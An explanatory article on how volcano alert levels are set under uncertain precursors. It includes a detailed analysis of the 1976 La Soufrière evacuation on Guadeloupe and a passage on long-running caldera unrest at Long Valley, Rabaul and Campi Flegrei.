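# Volcano alert levels: graded warnings when the signs are ambiguous

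## What volcano alert levels are and what they are based on

A volcano alert level is a published grade of a volcano's unrest or eruptive activity, meant for people on the ground. Unrest is activity above the volcano's normal background, such as more earthquakes, swelling ground or extra gas, and it may or may not lead to an eruption. The United States has four levels, and New Zealand has six, numbered 0 to 5.

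*Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) counts more than 80 volcano observatories worldwide and traces their alert scales to the 1980s. After the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens in Washington State, a dome of lava grew in the crater and exploded repeatedly. The new observatory there accurately warned of 19 of 21 explosions, in some cases three weeks ahead. That record made many scientists confident that they could predict eruptions precisely, and in 1985 the United Nations Disaster Relief Organisation published one of the first staged alert scales. But Mount St. Helens was in a repetitive phase, which gave its observers practice that they would not get at a volcano that becomes active after centuries of quiet.

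### What the instruments pick up

Magma, which is molten rock underground, has to force a path through solid rock to reach the surface. *Frequently Asked Questions About Eruption Precursors* explains that this breaks the rock or moves it aside, causing earthquakes and making the ground above heave. As the magma gets shallower, the pressure on it drops and gas comes out, which EarthScope, an American geophysics organisation, compares to opening a can of soda. The gases include carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and water vapour. Observatories therefore rely mostly on seismometers, on satellite positioning and radar that can detect ground movement of a few millimetres or centimetres, and on gas measurements.

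Each of these signs has other possible causes. Many volcanoes contain a hydrothermal system, which is groundwater circulating through hot rock. A rise in its heat or pressure can lift the ground, crack rock and drive gas out of vents without any magma moving. Ordinary faults near volcanoes also slip and produce swarms of earthquakes. Even when magma is responsible, it may not be rising. COMET's *Deformation Causes*, a guide from a British group that tracks ground movement by satellite, lists the cooling and crystallising of magma already in place as a cause of ground deformation.

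These causes are hard to tell apart. *Thoughts on the criteria to determine the origin of volcanic unrest* (Pritchard, 2019) reviews the evidence that might help: gas composition, the pattern of earthquakes and ground movement in space and time, heat output, and small changes in gravity. None of these is enough to identify the cause on its own. At several volcanoes, magma and groundwater were active at the same time, and specialists often disagree about the cause even at well-studied sites.

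Gas is probably the most useful of these clues, because hot groundwater and fresh magma give off different mixtures. According to *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions*, scientists at Poás in Costa Rica use the ratio of sulphur dioxide to carbon dioxide. A ratio of about 0.1 could separate groundwater-driven from magma-driven behaviour. Above 1.5, they consider magmatic gas to be reaching the shallow groundwater fast enough to cause eruptions. Other volcanoes would need their own thresholds.

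The cause of an earthquake swarm near a volcano can remain uncertain for months, as it did at the Greek island of Santorini in 2025. An intense swarm began offshore on the evening of 27 January. The ground on the island had risen by roughly 5 cm over the preceding half-year, which suggested magma. But faults under the same stretch of sea had produced a magnitude 7.5 earthquake and a tsunami in 1956, so an ordinary tectonic swarm was also a serious possibility, and a dangerous one. Scientists disagreed about the cause while the Greek authorities kept a state of emergency in force from 6 February to 3 March. In September, more than six months after the emergency ended, Isken, Karstens and colleagues (2025) published *Volcanic crisis reveals coupled magma system at Santorini and Kolumbo*, which combined data from more than 30,000 earthquakes with satellite and seafloor measurements. They concluded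 that about 0.31 cubic kilometres of magma had opened a crack some 13 km long, set off the regional faults as it moved, and stopped 3 to 5 km below the seafloor.

### Magma that stalls, and steam without fresh magma

Geologists call the movement of magma into surrounding rock an intrusion. Some intrusions lead to magmatic eruptions, which bring fresh molten rock to the surface, but many do not. "Magma intrudes into volcanoes way more frequently than they actually erupt," the volcanologist Hannah Dietterich said in KTOO's *An Alaska Peninsula volcano is showing signs of unrest* (2026). She was discussing Kupreanof, a remote Alaskan volcano with no confirmed eruption in recorded history, where she thought the magma would most likely stall too.

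An intrusion may stop because its pressure is too low to keep the rock open, because it loses gas or crystallises, or because no more magma follows from below. Faults can also help magma rise or help stop it. In March 2022, magma beneath São Jorge in the Azores rose from the upper mantle along a fault and stalled about 1.6 km below the surface. Hicks, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) call this a failed eruption and argue, in *Fault-mediated magma propagation and triggered seismicity*, that the fault first eased the magma's ascent and then helped to stop it. They found little build-up, only a few small, deep earthquakes in the preceding nine months and then two weeks with none. The main swarm and the ground movement began on the same day, and much of the ascent produced no earthquakes. The swarm continued for months after the ground had stopped moving, so its persistence was a poor guide to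 whether magma was still rising.

From the surface, an intrusion that will stall can look much like one that will erupt, so observatories keep the alert level raised while they revise the odds of an eruption. In May 2025 the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2025) reported that the intrusion under Mount Spurr, near Anchorage, had stalled. It kept the volcano at the second of its four alert levels because an explosive eruption like those of 1953 and 1992 was still possible, and it expected new signs to give days to weeks of warning before any eruption. In August the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2025) returned Spurr to the lowest level. Small earthquakes were still more frequent than before the unrest began in February 2024, but instruments had recorded no ground deformation since March.

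Phreatic eruptions, which are steam explosions that throw out old rock but no fresh magma, are a separate difficulty. Magma may supply the heat without moving towards the surface, so the usual signs of its ascent may be missing. According to the US Geological Survey's *How can we tell when a volcano will erupt?*, these explosions can occur with little or no warning as superheated water flashes to steam. A small, harmless one occurred at Korovin, in the Aleutian Islands, at 3:55 am on 16 July 2026, while the volcano was at the lowest alert level. The Alaska Volcano Observatory raised the level at 5:03 am, according to its *AVO/USGS Volcanic Activity Notice* (2026). The same volcano may be capable of both magmatic and steam-driven eruptions. *Ongoing multiparameter unrest at the Montagne Pelée volcano on Martinique* leaves open which kind could follow the unrest there, which began in 2019.

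### The four American levels

U.S. volcano observatories used their own scales until 2006, when the USGS replaced them with a single four-level scale. *U.S. Geological Survey's Alert Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006) sets out that scale, and a current USGS web page, *Volcanic alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*, gives the same four definitions. A separate four-colour code for aircraft usually rises and falls with the alert level.

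| Level | When activity is rising | When activity is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Typical background state, no eruption | Activity has ceased and the volcano is back at background |
| Advisory | Unrest above the known background | Activity has dropped significantly but not yet to background; close monitoring continues |
| Watch | Heightened or escalating unrest with increased potential of eruption, timeframe uncertain; or an eruption of limited hazard | High potential for renewed hazardous activity; or an eruption that has settled into a style of limited hazard |
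| Warning | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected | No higher level to come down from |

The agency defines a volcano's "background" activity from its own monitoring history or from similar volcanoes. This background can change, since activity that first looks anomalous may later count as normal. A volcano without ground instruments is listed as "unassigned" rather than Normal, because nobody can confirm that it is quiet. Its alert level can still be raised, because satellites and distant seismometers may detect unrest even where they cannot rule it out. Kupreanof had no instruments of its own when it was raised to Advisory in May 2026. The evidence was earthquakes up to magnitude 3.1, recorded by regional stations about 17 miles away, and sulphur dioxide in satellite data.

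Watch is the awkward level because it covers two quite different situations. In October 2026, the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2026) had Great Sitkin, in the Aleutians, at Watch for a slow outflow of lava that had begun in July 2021, with no explosions since May 2021. Kīlauea in Hawaii went from Advisory to Watch on 25 August 2026 for a much more urgent reason. Lava was spilling from a vent ahead of the 54th episode of an on-and-off eruption, and the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory's *HVO/USGS Volcanic Activity Notice* (2026) forecast lava fountains on 25 or 26 August, most likely within 12 hours. Both volcanoes had the same alert level, and only the accompanying text distinguished the slow outflow that had lasted five years from the lava fountains expected within hours.

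The definition also tends to become stronger when it is restated. When Watch is issued for unrest, it officially means an increased potential of eruption with no fixed timeframe. Maui Now's *Volcano Watch — USGS updates ‘Volcano Observatory Notice to Aviation’ alerts* (2026), a column that scientists of the Hawaiian observatory and their affiliates write for the public, describes it as a level for when "an eruption is likely". That is a stronger claim, and a reader could fairly hold the observatory to it.

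### Describing, forecasting and prescribing

The Watch level is problematic partly because an alert scale can describe what the volcano is doing now, forecast what it will do, or prescribe what people should do.

Potter, Scott and colleagues (2017) explain in *Challenges and Benefits of Standardising Early Warning Systems* that New Zealand's scale describes current activity, and that advice on what to do comes in other products. They put the American scale in the same class. That seems right for most of the American scale, but its upper two levels are partly forecasts because they use the terms "increased potential" and "imminent".

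The stages of the 1985 United Nations scale are forecasts, each giving an approximate time until the expected eruption and a recommended response. The five levels that Philippine scientists drew up for Pinatubo in 1991 also included time windows.

Japan's scale is prescriptive in that it specifies the danger areas and the extent of evacuation. It also outlines the activity that the authorities expect. The scale on Montserrat, in the Caribbean, is about as prescriptive as a scale can be, since the level of a zone determines who may enter it.

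What counts as a mistake depends on whether a scale describes unrest, forecasts eruptions or triggers evacuations. Spurr stayed at Advisory for months and never erupted, but the level was still correct because it described real unrest. It would have been wrong if Advisory meant that an eruption would occur within two weeks, and if the level had required evacuation, people would have left their homes for an eruption that didn't happen.

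In most countries scientists set the alert level and civil authorities order evacuations. At an American observatory the scientist in charge sets the level, usually after the staff agree, and the observatory then telephones the main agencies in a fixed order before emailing everyone else. The calls matter because the observatory's parent agency holds that a level alone does not give people enough information to decide what to do. The division of roles is less clear elsewhere. Fearnley and Beaven describe arrangements ranging from countries where the level in effect triggers the action to countries where the authorities decide without the scientists.

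The Italian volcanologist Paolo Papale argues for a stricter division of roles, in which scientists supply only probabilities, officials make the decisions, and alert levels are abolished. Fearnley and Beaven reply that the roles can't be separated this way in a real crisis, because scientists have to know what officials need and officials have to understand how unsure the scientists are. Their evidence comes only from the United States, where observatories have a duty to serve the public, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their view. Papale's position has obvious appeal after the 2009 earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila, where prosecutors put five scientists and two emergency managers on trial over their handling of uncertainty. But even with probabilities, someone still has to set a threshold for how likely an eruption must be to justify moving a town.

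### False alarms and missed alarms

That threshold can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the level is raised or people are evacuated, but the feared eruption does not come within the warning period. A missed alarm occurs when a dangerous eruption comes while the level is still too low to trigger protection. The warning period matters because a level with an "uncertain" timeframe has no date after which it counts as a false alarm. This protects the observatory from blame but makes its record hard to score.

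Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing an eruption. In an invented example, 20 of 100 episodes of unrest end in a dangerous eruption, and an observatory raises the alarm once earthquakes pass a certain daily count. With a low threshold, it catches 18 of the 20 eruptions but also raises the alarm in 35 of the 80 harmless episodes. Doubling the threshold cuts false alarms from 35 to 8 but increases missed eruptions from 2 to 9. As long as harmless and dangerous episodes overlap in their earthquake counts, no threshold eliminates both errors. Better evidence, such as a gas ratio that distinguishes magma from hot groundwater, can reduce both.

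The right threshold for an alarm depends on which precautions it triggers. Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not the volcano erupts, and prevents a loss *L* if it does. If the probability of an eruption is *p*, the precaution is worth taking on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must exceed *C*/*L*. Closing a summit path might cost 1 unit and prevent a loss of 100, so it is worth doing at any probability above 1%. Evacuating a town might cost 100 and prevent a loss of 500, so the probability would have to be above 20%.

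If the chance of eruption is 5%, an observatory with a single alarm must either evacuate the town far too early or leave walkers on the summit. With several levels, it can close the path at once and save the evacuation for later, while officials check buses and shelters. The extra levels give each precaution its own threshold, although they don't make the forecast more accurate. A false alarm at the lowest level then causes little disruption, and people are less likely to be unprepared if an alarm at the highest level is missed.

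Even low alert levels can have drawbacks, however. Fearnley and Beaven cite a study of Quito, where a yellow alert for the nearby volcano Guagua Pichincha in 1998 itself affected a vulnerable population. Countries will not agree on which drawbacks are acceptable. Potter and colleagues quote Winson and colleagues, who reviewed alert levels around the world in 2014, as inviting each country to weigh the drawbacks of more alerts against the benefit of greater accuracy and to decide with its own people.

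## Guadeloupe 1976: 73,600 people evacuated and no major eruption

In August 1976 the French authorities on Guadeloupe, in the eastern Caribbean, moved 73,600 people away from La Soufrière volcano because they feared a large eruption, which never came. Nobody died, the evacuation cost about $342 million, and many islanders came to regard it as a mistake. In *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) reconstruct the crisis almost day by day and try to estimate how likely an eruption had been.

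### A year of earthquakes, then an explosion

From 1956 to mid-1975, instruments at La Soufrière recorded about 15 earthquakes a month. A swarm of 30 struck in July 1975, and a second swarm of 296 followed in November and December. A third, from March to early July 1976, brought 2,713 earthquakes, of which people on the island felt 59. The volcano's steam vents showed no discernible change throughout.

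Michel Feuillard, who ran the local observatory, warned on 13 November 1975 that the unrest could lead to an eruption. The prefect, who represents the French state on the island, asked for a contingency plan the same day and made it public in April 1976. On 23 April Feuillard thought nothing was likely for four months at the current rate of earthquakes, but on 30 April he called an eruption probable in July or August if the unrest went on. In May the President of France visited and asked for a policy of zero risk. Taken literally, that policy would justify evacuation for any chance of an eruption, whatever the harm or expense.

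The volcano exploded at 8:55 am on 8 July. The blast opened a fracture 400 metres long, darkened the sky for 20 minutes and set off a mudflow that ran 3.5 km. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Over the next two days the prefect emptied the hospitals and the prison, and on 10 July he asked everyone to go back to normal life. By 22 July nearly all of them were home.

The prefect did not use the first alert stage of the contingency plan. Five weeks later he went straight to the second stage, which meant evacuating the whole danger area. Although the plan was graded, residents were given no official intermediate stage before they had to leave home.

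### Tazieff's case for staying

Haroun Tazieff headed the volcano observatories of the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris (IPGP), including the one on Guadeloupe. He arrived on 13 July with a team mostly of chemists. Ten days later, in *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière*, Tazieff (1976) put the chance of an eruption within several days at almost nil. He wrote that people could count on about a week of calm, counted afresh each day as long as nothing changed.

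Much of Tazieff's evidence came from the explosion. The ash was all old rock, with no fresh lava. Dead plants beside the fracture showed that the gas had been no hotter than boiling water. The water spurting from the vents was quickly becoming less acidic, with its pH rising from 1.1 on 14 July to 4.6 on 17 July. These signs fitted a phreatic (steam-driven) eruption, and most such eruptions are modest. He also reasoned that if the earthquakes marked the top of a rising column of magma, the column was still at least 1 km down. Magma as stiff as La Soufrière's would need several months or more to rise that far.

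He added that the volcano had not erupted violently in its recorded history. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because written records start with European settlement in 1635, and Hincks and colleagues date the last confirmed magmatic eruption to about 1530. He also cited earthquake crises on nearby Montserrat that had ended without an eruption, though the volcano there began a long eruption in 1995.

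The report contains more doubt than its headline suggests. Tazieff listed the continuing earthquakes, whose meaning he called unclear, and a fairly high proportion of sulphurous gas. He declared only the foot of the volcano safe and warned that a longer or stronger eruption would be much harder to diagnose. He explained that he had taken a categorical line to shorten the voluntary evacuation as much as possible. His reason was humane, but as a result the public heard a firmer forecast than the evidence supported.

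Tazieff's argument was weakest on warning time. He expected at least two days between the first eruptive activity and any climax, enough time to get people out. Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983), in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, later cited a count of historical eruptions at comparable Caribbean volcanoes. Pyroclastic flows, the fast, hot avalanches of gas, ash and rock that cause most of the deaths in such eruptions, followed in 5 of 16 cases, and in at least two of those they came less than two days after the start. Beauducel and Besson (2008), in *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)*, put the time needed for a full evacuation at three days. If so, two days of warning would not have been enough even if Tazieff had been right about everything else.

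### Brousse, Tomblin and the fresh glass

Tazieff left for Ecuador on 26 July after recommending that the prefect call on his colleague Tomblin, head of the Seismic Research Unit in Trinidad, if activity increased again. Activity did increase. The volcano exploded on 24, 25 and 27 July and again on 9 August, and July had 1,220 earthquakes, 81 times the normal monthly number. On 10 August Tomblin estimated a 0.25 probability that magma was present and, if it was, a 0.5 probability of a large eruption.

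Two days later the volcano was venting ash, and scientists who examined the ash reported that 40% of it was fresh glass. Volcanic glass forms when molten rock cools too quickly to grow crystals. Hot, acidic groundwater soon turns it to clay, so clean glass suggested that new magma had come close to the surface. In July there had been no such evidence, and Tazieff could point out that the ash was all old.

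Professor Robert Brousse, who led the government-appointed scientific committee, returned to the island on 13 August. He agreed with Feuillard and Tomblin that the unrest was escalating, that magma lay at depth and that an eruption might be imminent. Villages near the volcano had emptied the day before, and that evening the prefect ordered everyone except civil servants to leave the southern part of the island's western half. About 33,600 people had left so far. On 15 August the three scientists told officials that the process was irreversible and that a pyroclastic flow could strike anywhere around the volcano. The prefect ordered a general evacuation at 8:40 am, and the remaining 40,000 people were out by 9 pm, without injuries. Roughly 2,000 people refused to go. *Les événements de 1976 en Guadeloupe*, a doctoral thesis by De Vanssay (1979), describes residents fleeing to find shelter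 because they believed La Soufrière was about to explode.

By then the official statements no longer matched the estimates. Tomblin's two numbers multiply to a 12.5% chance of a large eruption, so the most likely outcome was no large eruption. On 16 August the prefect put the probability that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Brousse expected an explosion of 30 megatons. An adviser can be right to recommend evacuation at a one-in-eight chance, but a public that has heard "almost certain" will judge him by whether the volcano erupts.

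Hincks and colleagues call the influence of the fresh glass report pivotal, since no other measurement could settle whether magma was involved. The glass was only part of the case, because the earthquakes and explosions were also increasing, and Tomblin had given his estimate before anyone reported glass. But it looked like direct proof of magma, and the report came when the prefect had to decide.

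Later findings cast doubt on the evidence for fresh magma. On 19 September the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States reported no fresh glass in the ash of 8 July, and two days later a French team found no sign of new magmatic gas. Other published analyses found up to 10% by weight of glassy fragments in the crisis's ash, far less than the 40% of 12 August or the 85% that scientists reported from the explosion of 30 August. In one passage Hincks and colleagues trace the fragments to pumice from the 1530 eruption, which lay under the summit until the steam blasts dug it up. In another they are less certain, and say the August sample may even have been misidentified clay.

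Meanwhile, the quarrel had become personal. Tazieff returned on 29 August and contradicted Brousse. The next day, an explosion injured him while he was at the summit with Claude Allègre, the new director of IPGP. On 31 August he said that people could safely return to work during the day. Allègre disagreed, and in mid-September he and a colleague reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation. Within a week, however, he had told the prefect that the ash contained no fresh glass. In October Tazieff attacked IPGP over its glass report. The institute removed him as head of its observatories on 27 October, and he resigned.

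Tazieff was right about the ash and that no large eruption was coming, but most later researchers lean towards Brousse on the cause. Feuillard and colleagues concluded in 1983 that extra heat and gas from a magma chamber about 6 km down had driven the explosions, and called the episode a "still-born magmatic eruption". They pointed to swarms of earthquakes that climbed from about 6 km towards the surface within minutes or hours, and to magnetic changes that fitted pressure building in the chamber. Feuillard and his co-author Allègre had both taken part in the dispute, so they were hardly neutral, but studies of chlorine in the hot springs have since supported their conclusion. A rival model explains the explosions without any change in the magma. In this model, clay seals off the groundwater, heat from below builds up pressure, and the seal breaks.

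### Four months or six

People began returning within weeks, in stages. From 6 September they could enter most of the zone between 5:30 am and 6 pm to work. In mid-September a new risk map led the prefect to reopen two outlying areas, Capesterre and Vieux-Habitants, day and night, and more areas reopened on 4 October. From 27 October, residents of the town of Basse-Terre, the island's capital, could come and go in the daytime without a permit.

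An international committee of scientists met from 15 to 18 November. It could not determine whether the crisis was purely steam-driven or caused by a deep intrusion of magma, but it judged the direct risk low and recommended that people return. The government declared every area safe from 1 December. Many residents of the towns nearest the volcano did not want to go back because ash and gas were still coming down there.

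Hincks and colleagues call this a six-month evacuation in their text, but their timeline has it end on 15 December, four months after the general order. The official evacuation seems to have lasted four months, with the longer figure including the roughly six months it took for everybody to return home. On 15 December people had reoccupied only part of the zone. The timeline places full reoccupation in the phase from 5 January to 1 March 1977, which includes the six-month mark in mid-February. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, give "4 to 6 months".

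The volcano was still exploding as residents returned. It exploded nine more times between 5 January and 1 March 1977, and some of these explosions were among the largest of the crisis. After months away, during which the volcano had seemed to do very little, residents came home to ash on their roofs and in their drinking water.

### Reconstructing the odds

Whether the evacuation was reasonable depends on how likely a dangerous eruption was, given what people could have known in August 1976. Hincks and colleagues estimated this probability with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability assigned to each link.

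Some parts of the diagram are hidden states that nobody can observe directly, such as whether magma is entering the chamber at 5 km or deeper, whether it is rising above that depth, and whether it is disturbing the groundwater. Ten others are observations, including the number of earthquakes, how many are shallow, tilting of the ground, sulphur dioxide and fresh glass. The last part is the outcome over the next three months, which can be no eruption, a steam eruption, a magmatic eruption, or a magmatic blast (an explosion directed sideways).

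The links run from causes to signs. Each one needs a probability, such as how likely shallow earthquakes are if magma is rising and how likely they are if it isn't. The researchers could not estimate these probabilities from the records of 1976, so they asked seven volcanologists over two days in November 2007. For each of 62 items, every expert gave a best estimate, plus low and high limits that the true value would rarely fall outside. The researchers weighted the experts equally and turned their estimates into a range of possible probabilities for each link. They then entered the observations available on a given date, and the network calculated the probabilities of the hidden states from the signs, and of the outcome from the hidden states. The researchers ran the network 10,000 times, drawing new values from the ranges each time, so that the results reflected the experts' uncertainty.

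An invented example shows how to reason from the signs back to their cause, and why the glass mattered so much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that magma is rising, and that shallow earthquakes occur 80% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it isn't. Out of 100 such situations, 8 have both rising magma and shallow earthquakes, and 18 have the earthquakes without rising magma. Seeing the earthquakes therefore raises the chance of rising magma from 10% to 8 in 26, or about 31%.

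Suppose that observers report fresh glass in 60% of cases with rising magma. If they also report it in only 5% of cases without rising magma, a report raises the chance of magma to 84%. But if microscopists mistake old glass from the vent for fresh glass in 40% of cases without rising magma, a report raises the chance only to 40%. The difference comes entirely from how often fresh glass is reported when there is no rising magma, and nobody in August 1976 had a good figure for that.

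The network's estimates hardly changed during the year of earthquakes. Until early July 1976, the chance of a magmatic eruption within three months almost certainly stayed below 1%. From 9 July the median estimate was 0.3. For 31 August, near the peak of the crisis, the network gave a mean probability of about 0.5 for no eruption and about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption or blast. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not favour either outcome clearly enough for anyone to be sure. These estimates were also very uncertain. *Using Bayesian Belief Networks and event trees for volcanic hazard assessment* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2013) reports that the 5th and 95th percentiles for "no eruption" were 0.8 apart.

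There are good reasons not to rely on the 0.4. The network left only about 0.1 for a steam eruption, but nine steam explosions occurred in the three months after 31 August. It could not account for the volcano's eight earlier explosions, a flaw that Hincks and colleagues acknowledge. It also put every month with more than 120 earthquakes into a single top category, so the 668 of June counted the same as the 5,989 of August. Finally, it treated the report of fresh glass as reliable. Correcting for the glass would presumably lower the 0.4, though the estimate was already 0.3 for 9 July, a month before anybody mentioned glass.

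Hindsight is harder to correct for. The experts were supposed to use only the observations available in 1976, but they knew what volcanologists had learned in the thirty years since, and they discussed an analysis of the earthquakes that appeared in 1979. There were only seven experts, which is close to the minimum for this method, and some of them knew the crisis well. Willy Aspinall, one of the paper's four authors, took part in the exercise and had helped to monitor the volcano in 1976. Another author, Jean-Christophe Komorowski, later directed its observatory. The paper describes the exercise as rather perfunctory and acknowledges that some of the probabilities may be too high.

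### The cost of each expected death averted

Tomblin gave his estimate five days before the general order, so it has none of these problems. It is also lower than the network's, which makes it a stricter test of whether the evacuation was justified.

The chance of a large eruption was 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. No source gives the share of the 73,600 people who would have died if they had stayed and a large eruption had come, so estimating deaths requires an assumption. If the share was half, a large eruption would have killed 36,800 people, and the expected number of deaths was 0.125 × 36,800 = 4,600. Dividing 342 million dollars by 4,600 gives about 74,000 dollars, in 1976 money, for each expected death averted.

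Half is probably too high. A pyroclastic flow usually runs down one or two sides of a volcano, and the evacuated zone lay on several. By September officials considered some of its outlying areas much less threatened. Many people would also have left on their own, as 25,000 did in July. But the 1902 eruption of Montagne Pelée on Martinique, which everyone involved had in mind, caused the third-highest volcanic death toll since 1600.

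The answer also depends on how long people stay away. If costs built up evenly over the four months, each month cost about 85 million dollars. The table uses Tomblin's 12.5% throughout and varies the other two figures.

| Length and cost of evacuation | If half would have died | If one in ten | If one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, $85 million | $19,000 | $93,000 | $930,000 |
| 4 months, $342 million | $74,000 | $370,000 | $3.7 million |
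| 8 months, $684 million | $150,000 | $740,000 | $7.4 million |

The top row makes short evacuations look too cost-effective, because it assumes that the eruption would have come within that one month. The timeline gives no period for Tomblin's estimate. If the danger was spread evenly over the four months, going home after one would have saved three-quarters of the money but also given up three-quarters of the protection, and the cost per death averted would have stayed at 74,000 dollars. Leaving early and returning early lowers that cost only if most of the danger comes at the start.

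For the same reason, each further month of evacuation needs its own justification. Suppose that by October, with the glass report discredited, the chance of a large eruption in the coming month had dropped to 1%. If such an eruption would have killed one in ten residents, keeping everyone away for that month would have cost about 1.2 million dollars per expected death averted, three times the figure for the evacuation as a whole. The 1% is invented, but nobody seems to have published a real estimate for officials to use.

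Whether such prices are worth paying depends on the value a society puts on preventing a death. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* (Woo, 2018) uses 10 million dollars for present-day Japan and cites a similar figure for the United States. That is far too high for Guadeloupe in 1976, if only because a dollar bought several times as much then. At 1 million dollars, the cost-to-loss rule from the previous section justifies evacuation when the chance of a large eruption exceeds 0.9% if half the people would die, 4.6% if one in ten would, and 46% if one in a hundred would. Tomblin's 12.5% is well above the first two thresholds and well below the third. The network's 40% is also below the third, but only slightly.

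The case for leaving depended at least as much on how deadly an eruption would be, and for whom, as on whether there was magma under the volcano, but the scientists argued mainly about the magma. The 342 million dollars is an underestimate because it omits uninsured belongings, grazing livestock, and any effects of the evacuation on people's lives and their trust in the authorities.

### Whether it was a blunder

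Some criticism of the evacuation rests only on the fact that no major eruption followed, which is a poor argument. Woo describes the tendency to judge decisions by their outcomes, regardless of the odds when they were made. Tomblin estimated that a volcano in this state would leave the town unharmed seven times out of eight, and a justified evacuation would look like a false alarm each of those seven times.

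A better objection is to how the decision was made. Global Chance's *L'affaire de la Soufrière* argues that nobody seriously debated the quality of the alarming measurements or scientists' interpretation of them, or asked what a magmatic eruption would mean for the different zones around the volcano. The handling of the glass found in the ash supports this criticism. The finding carried great weight in mid-August, but no contradiction was published until 19 September, although a second laboratory could have examined the ash much sooner.

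The point about zones is also fair. The Geological Survey had drawn a risk map by June, but Feuillard thought it exaggerated the danger from pyroclastic flows, and its author made only modest claims for it. Westercamp (1976), in *Dynamismes éruptifs et zonation des risques volcaniques à la Soufrière de Guadeloupe*, called such maps rather subjective given the state of knowledge at the time. Without a map that people trusted, the prefect had little basis for evacuating only the nearest towns.

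Hincks and colleagues, however, find that the decision to evacuate was rational and defensible. Their network is too unreliable to support that conclusion alone, and some of them had ties to the events, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the network. Tomblin's figure supports it unless the death rate would have been very low, and so does the delay between steam and magma at other volcanoes. Beauducel and Besson list four eruptions since 1976 in which fresh magma followed the first steam explosion, after 53 days at Mount St. Helens, 67 at Pinatubo, 121 on Montserrat and 186 at Unzen in Japan. With the same delays, counted from 8 July, magma would have reached the surface of La Soufrière between the end of August and early January. The list includes only eruptions in which magma did arrive, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens, but it does show that a quiet month after the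 first explosion didn't mean the danger had passed.

The certainty on both sides is hard to defend. Claims of an "irreversible" process and odds of 1 in 10,000 against calm went far beyond the measurements, and so did Tazieff's assurances. The length of the evacuation is also open to criticism. Officials had strong grounds for moving people in August but much weaker grounds for keeping them away by October, and they had never set out what evidence would let people go home. They improvised the return area by area while the scientists argued in public. At Pinatubo in 1991, by contrast, scientists included rules for lowering the alert in the scale itself.

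### Lost trust and a restless volcano

The evacuation permanently harmed the town of Basse-Terre. Before the crisis the authorities had already planned to move its banana port to Pointe-à-Pitre, the island's commercial centre, and the months the town stood empty sped up the move. Komorowski and colleagues (2015) report that four decades later many people still believed experts had exaggerated the danger for political reasons. They describe a wider distrust of science that drew on older grievances about rule from mainland France. Abroad, the episode became a standard example of a false alarm. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanoes* used it to open an article about dire warnings that don't come true.

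This is a practical problem for the observatory because La Soufrière is restless again. Earthquakes and steam activity increased in 1992, strongly acidic, chlorine-rich gas appeared in 1997, and gas flow and temperatures were still rising in 2008. Hincks and colleagues describe the unrest as mild but persistent. Beauducel and Besson were more worried because, if magma did rise in 1976, it may already have stopped about 2 km below the surface, and a future eruption could then come with weaker warning signs than those that led to the 1976 evacuation. Beauducel had run the observatory until the year before they wrote, and they listed regaining the public's confidence among its priorities.

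## Long Valley, Rabaul and Campi Flegrei: unrest that lasts for years

The crisis on Guadeloupe peaked within months, but unrest at a large caldera can last for decades, and officials may have to keep a middle alert level in place for years. A caldera is a broad basin that forms when a huge eruption drains so much magma that the ground above collapses. Long Valley, in California, is a caldera about 15 km by 30 km. Rabaul, a harbour town in Papua New Guinea, lies inside another, and Campi Flegrei is a third, just west of Naples. All three became restless in the early 1980s.

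In *Historical Unrest at Large Calderas of the World* (1988), Newhall and Dzurisin gathered almost 1,300 episodes of unrest at 138 large calderas, as Johnson recounts in *Fire Mountains of the Islands* (2013). They concluded that unrest was more likely to subside than to lead directly to an eruption, but that a devastating eruption could still come with little further warning.

The floor of a caldera is typically a block of rock, kilometres across, that once sank along a ring of faults and now lies above the magma reservoir. New magma, gas or hot groundwater can lift this block and make the faults slip without opening a path to the surface. At Rabaul, volcanologists mapped more than a thousand earthquakes from 1971 to 1983, most of them less than 4 km deep. The earthquakes formed a ring about 10 km long, which the volcanologists interpreted as the edge of the block that sank in the last great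 collapse, about 1,400 years ago.

### Long Valley and the notice of 1982

On 25 May 1980, a week after Mount St. Helens erupted, strong earthquakes began to shake Mammoth Lakes, a ski town on the edge of Long Valley. Four of them reached magnitude 6 within 48 hours. Surveyors then found that the centre of the caldera had risen 25 cm. Bailey and Hill (1990), in *Magmatic unrest at Long Valley Caldera, California, 1980-1990*, considered this a strong sign that magma had entered the chamber below.

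Swarms of smaller earthquakes continued for two years. According to *Tilt measurements at Long Valley caldera, California, May-August 1982* (1982), the swarms led the US Geological Survey (USGS) to issue a Notice of Potential Volcanic Hazard on 28 May 1982. A notice was the lowest of three levels, below a watch and a warning. The agency meant it to prompt closer monitoring and simple preparations, such as a household emergency kit.

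Residents first read about the volcanic hazard in a newspaper. The agency's director and the California governor's office were still discussing the wording of the official notice when a science writer at the Los Angeles Times found out, and his article appeared the day before the notice. County officials knew about the earthquake hazard but had heard nothing about a volcano, according to Fearnley (2011), *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with the agency's scientists.

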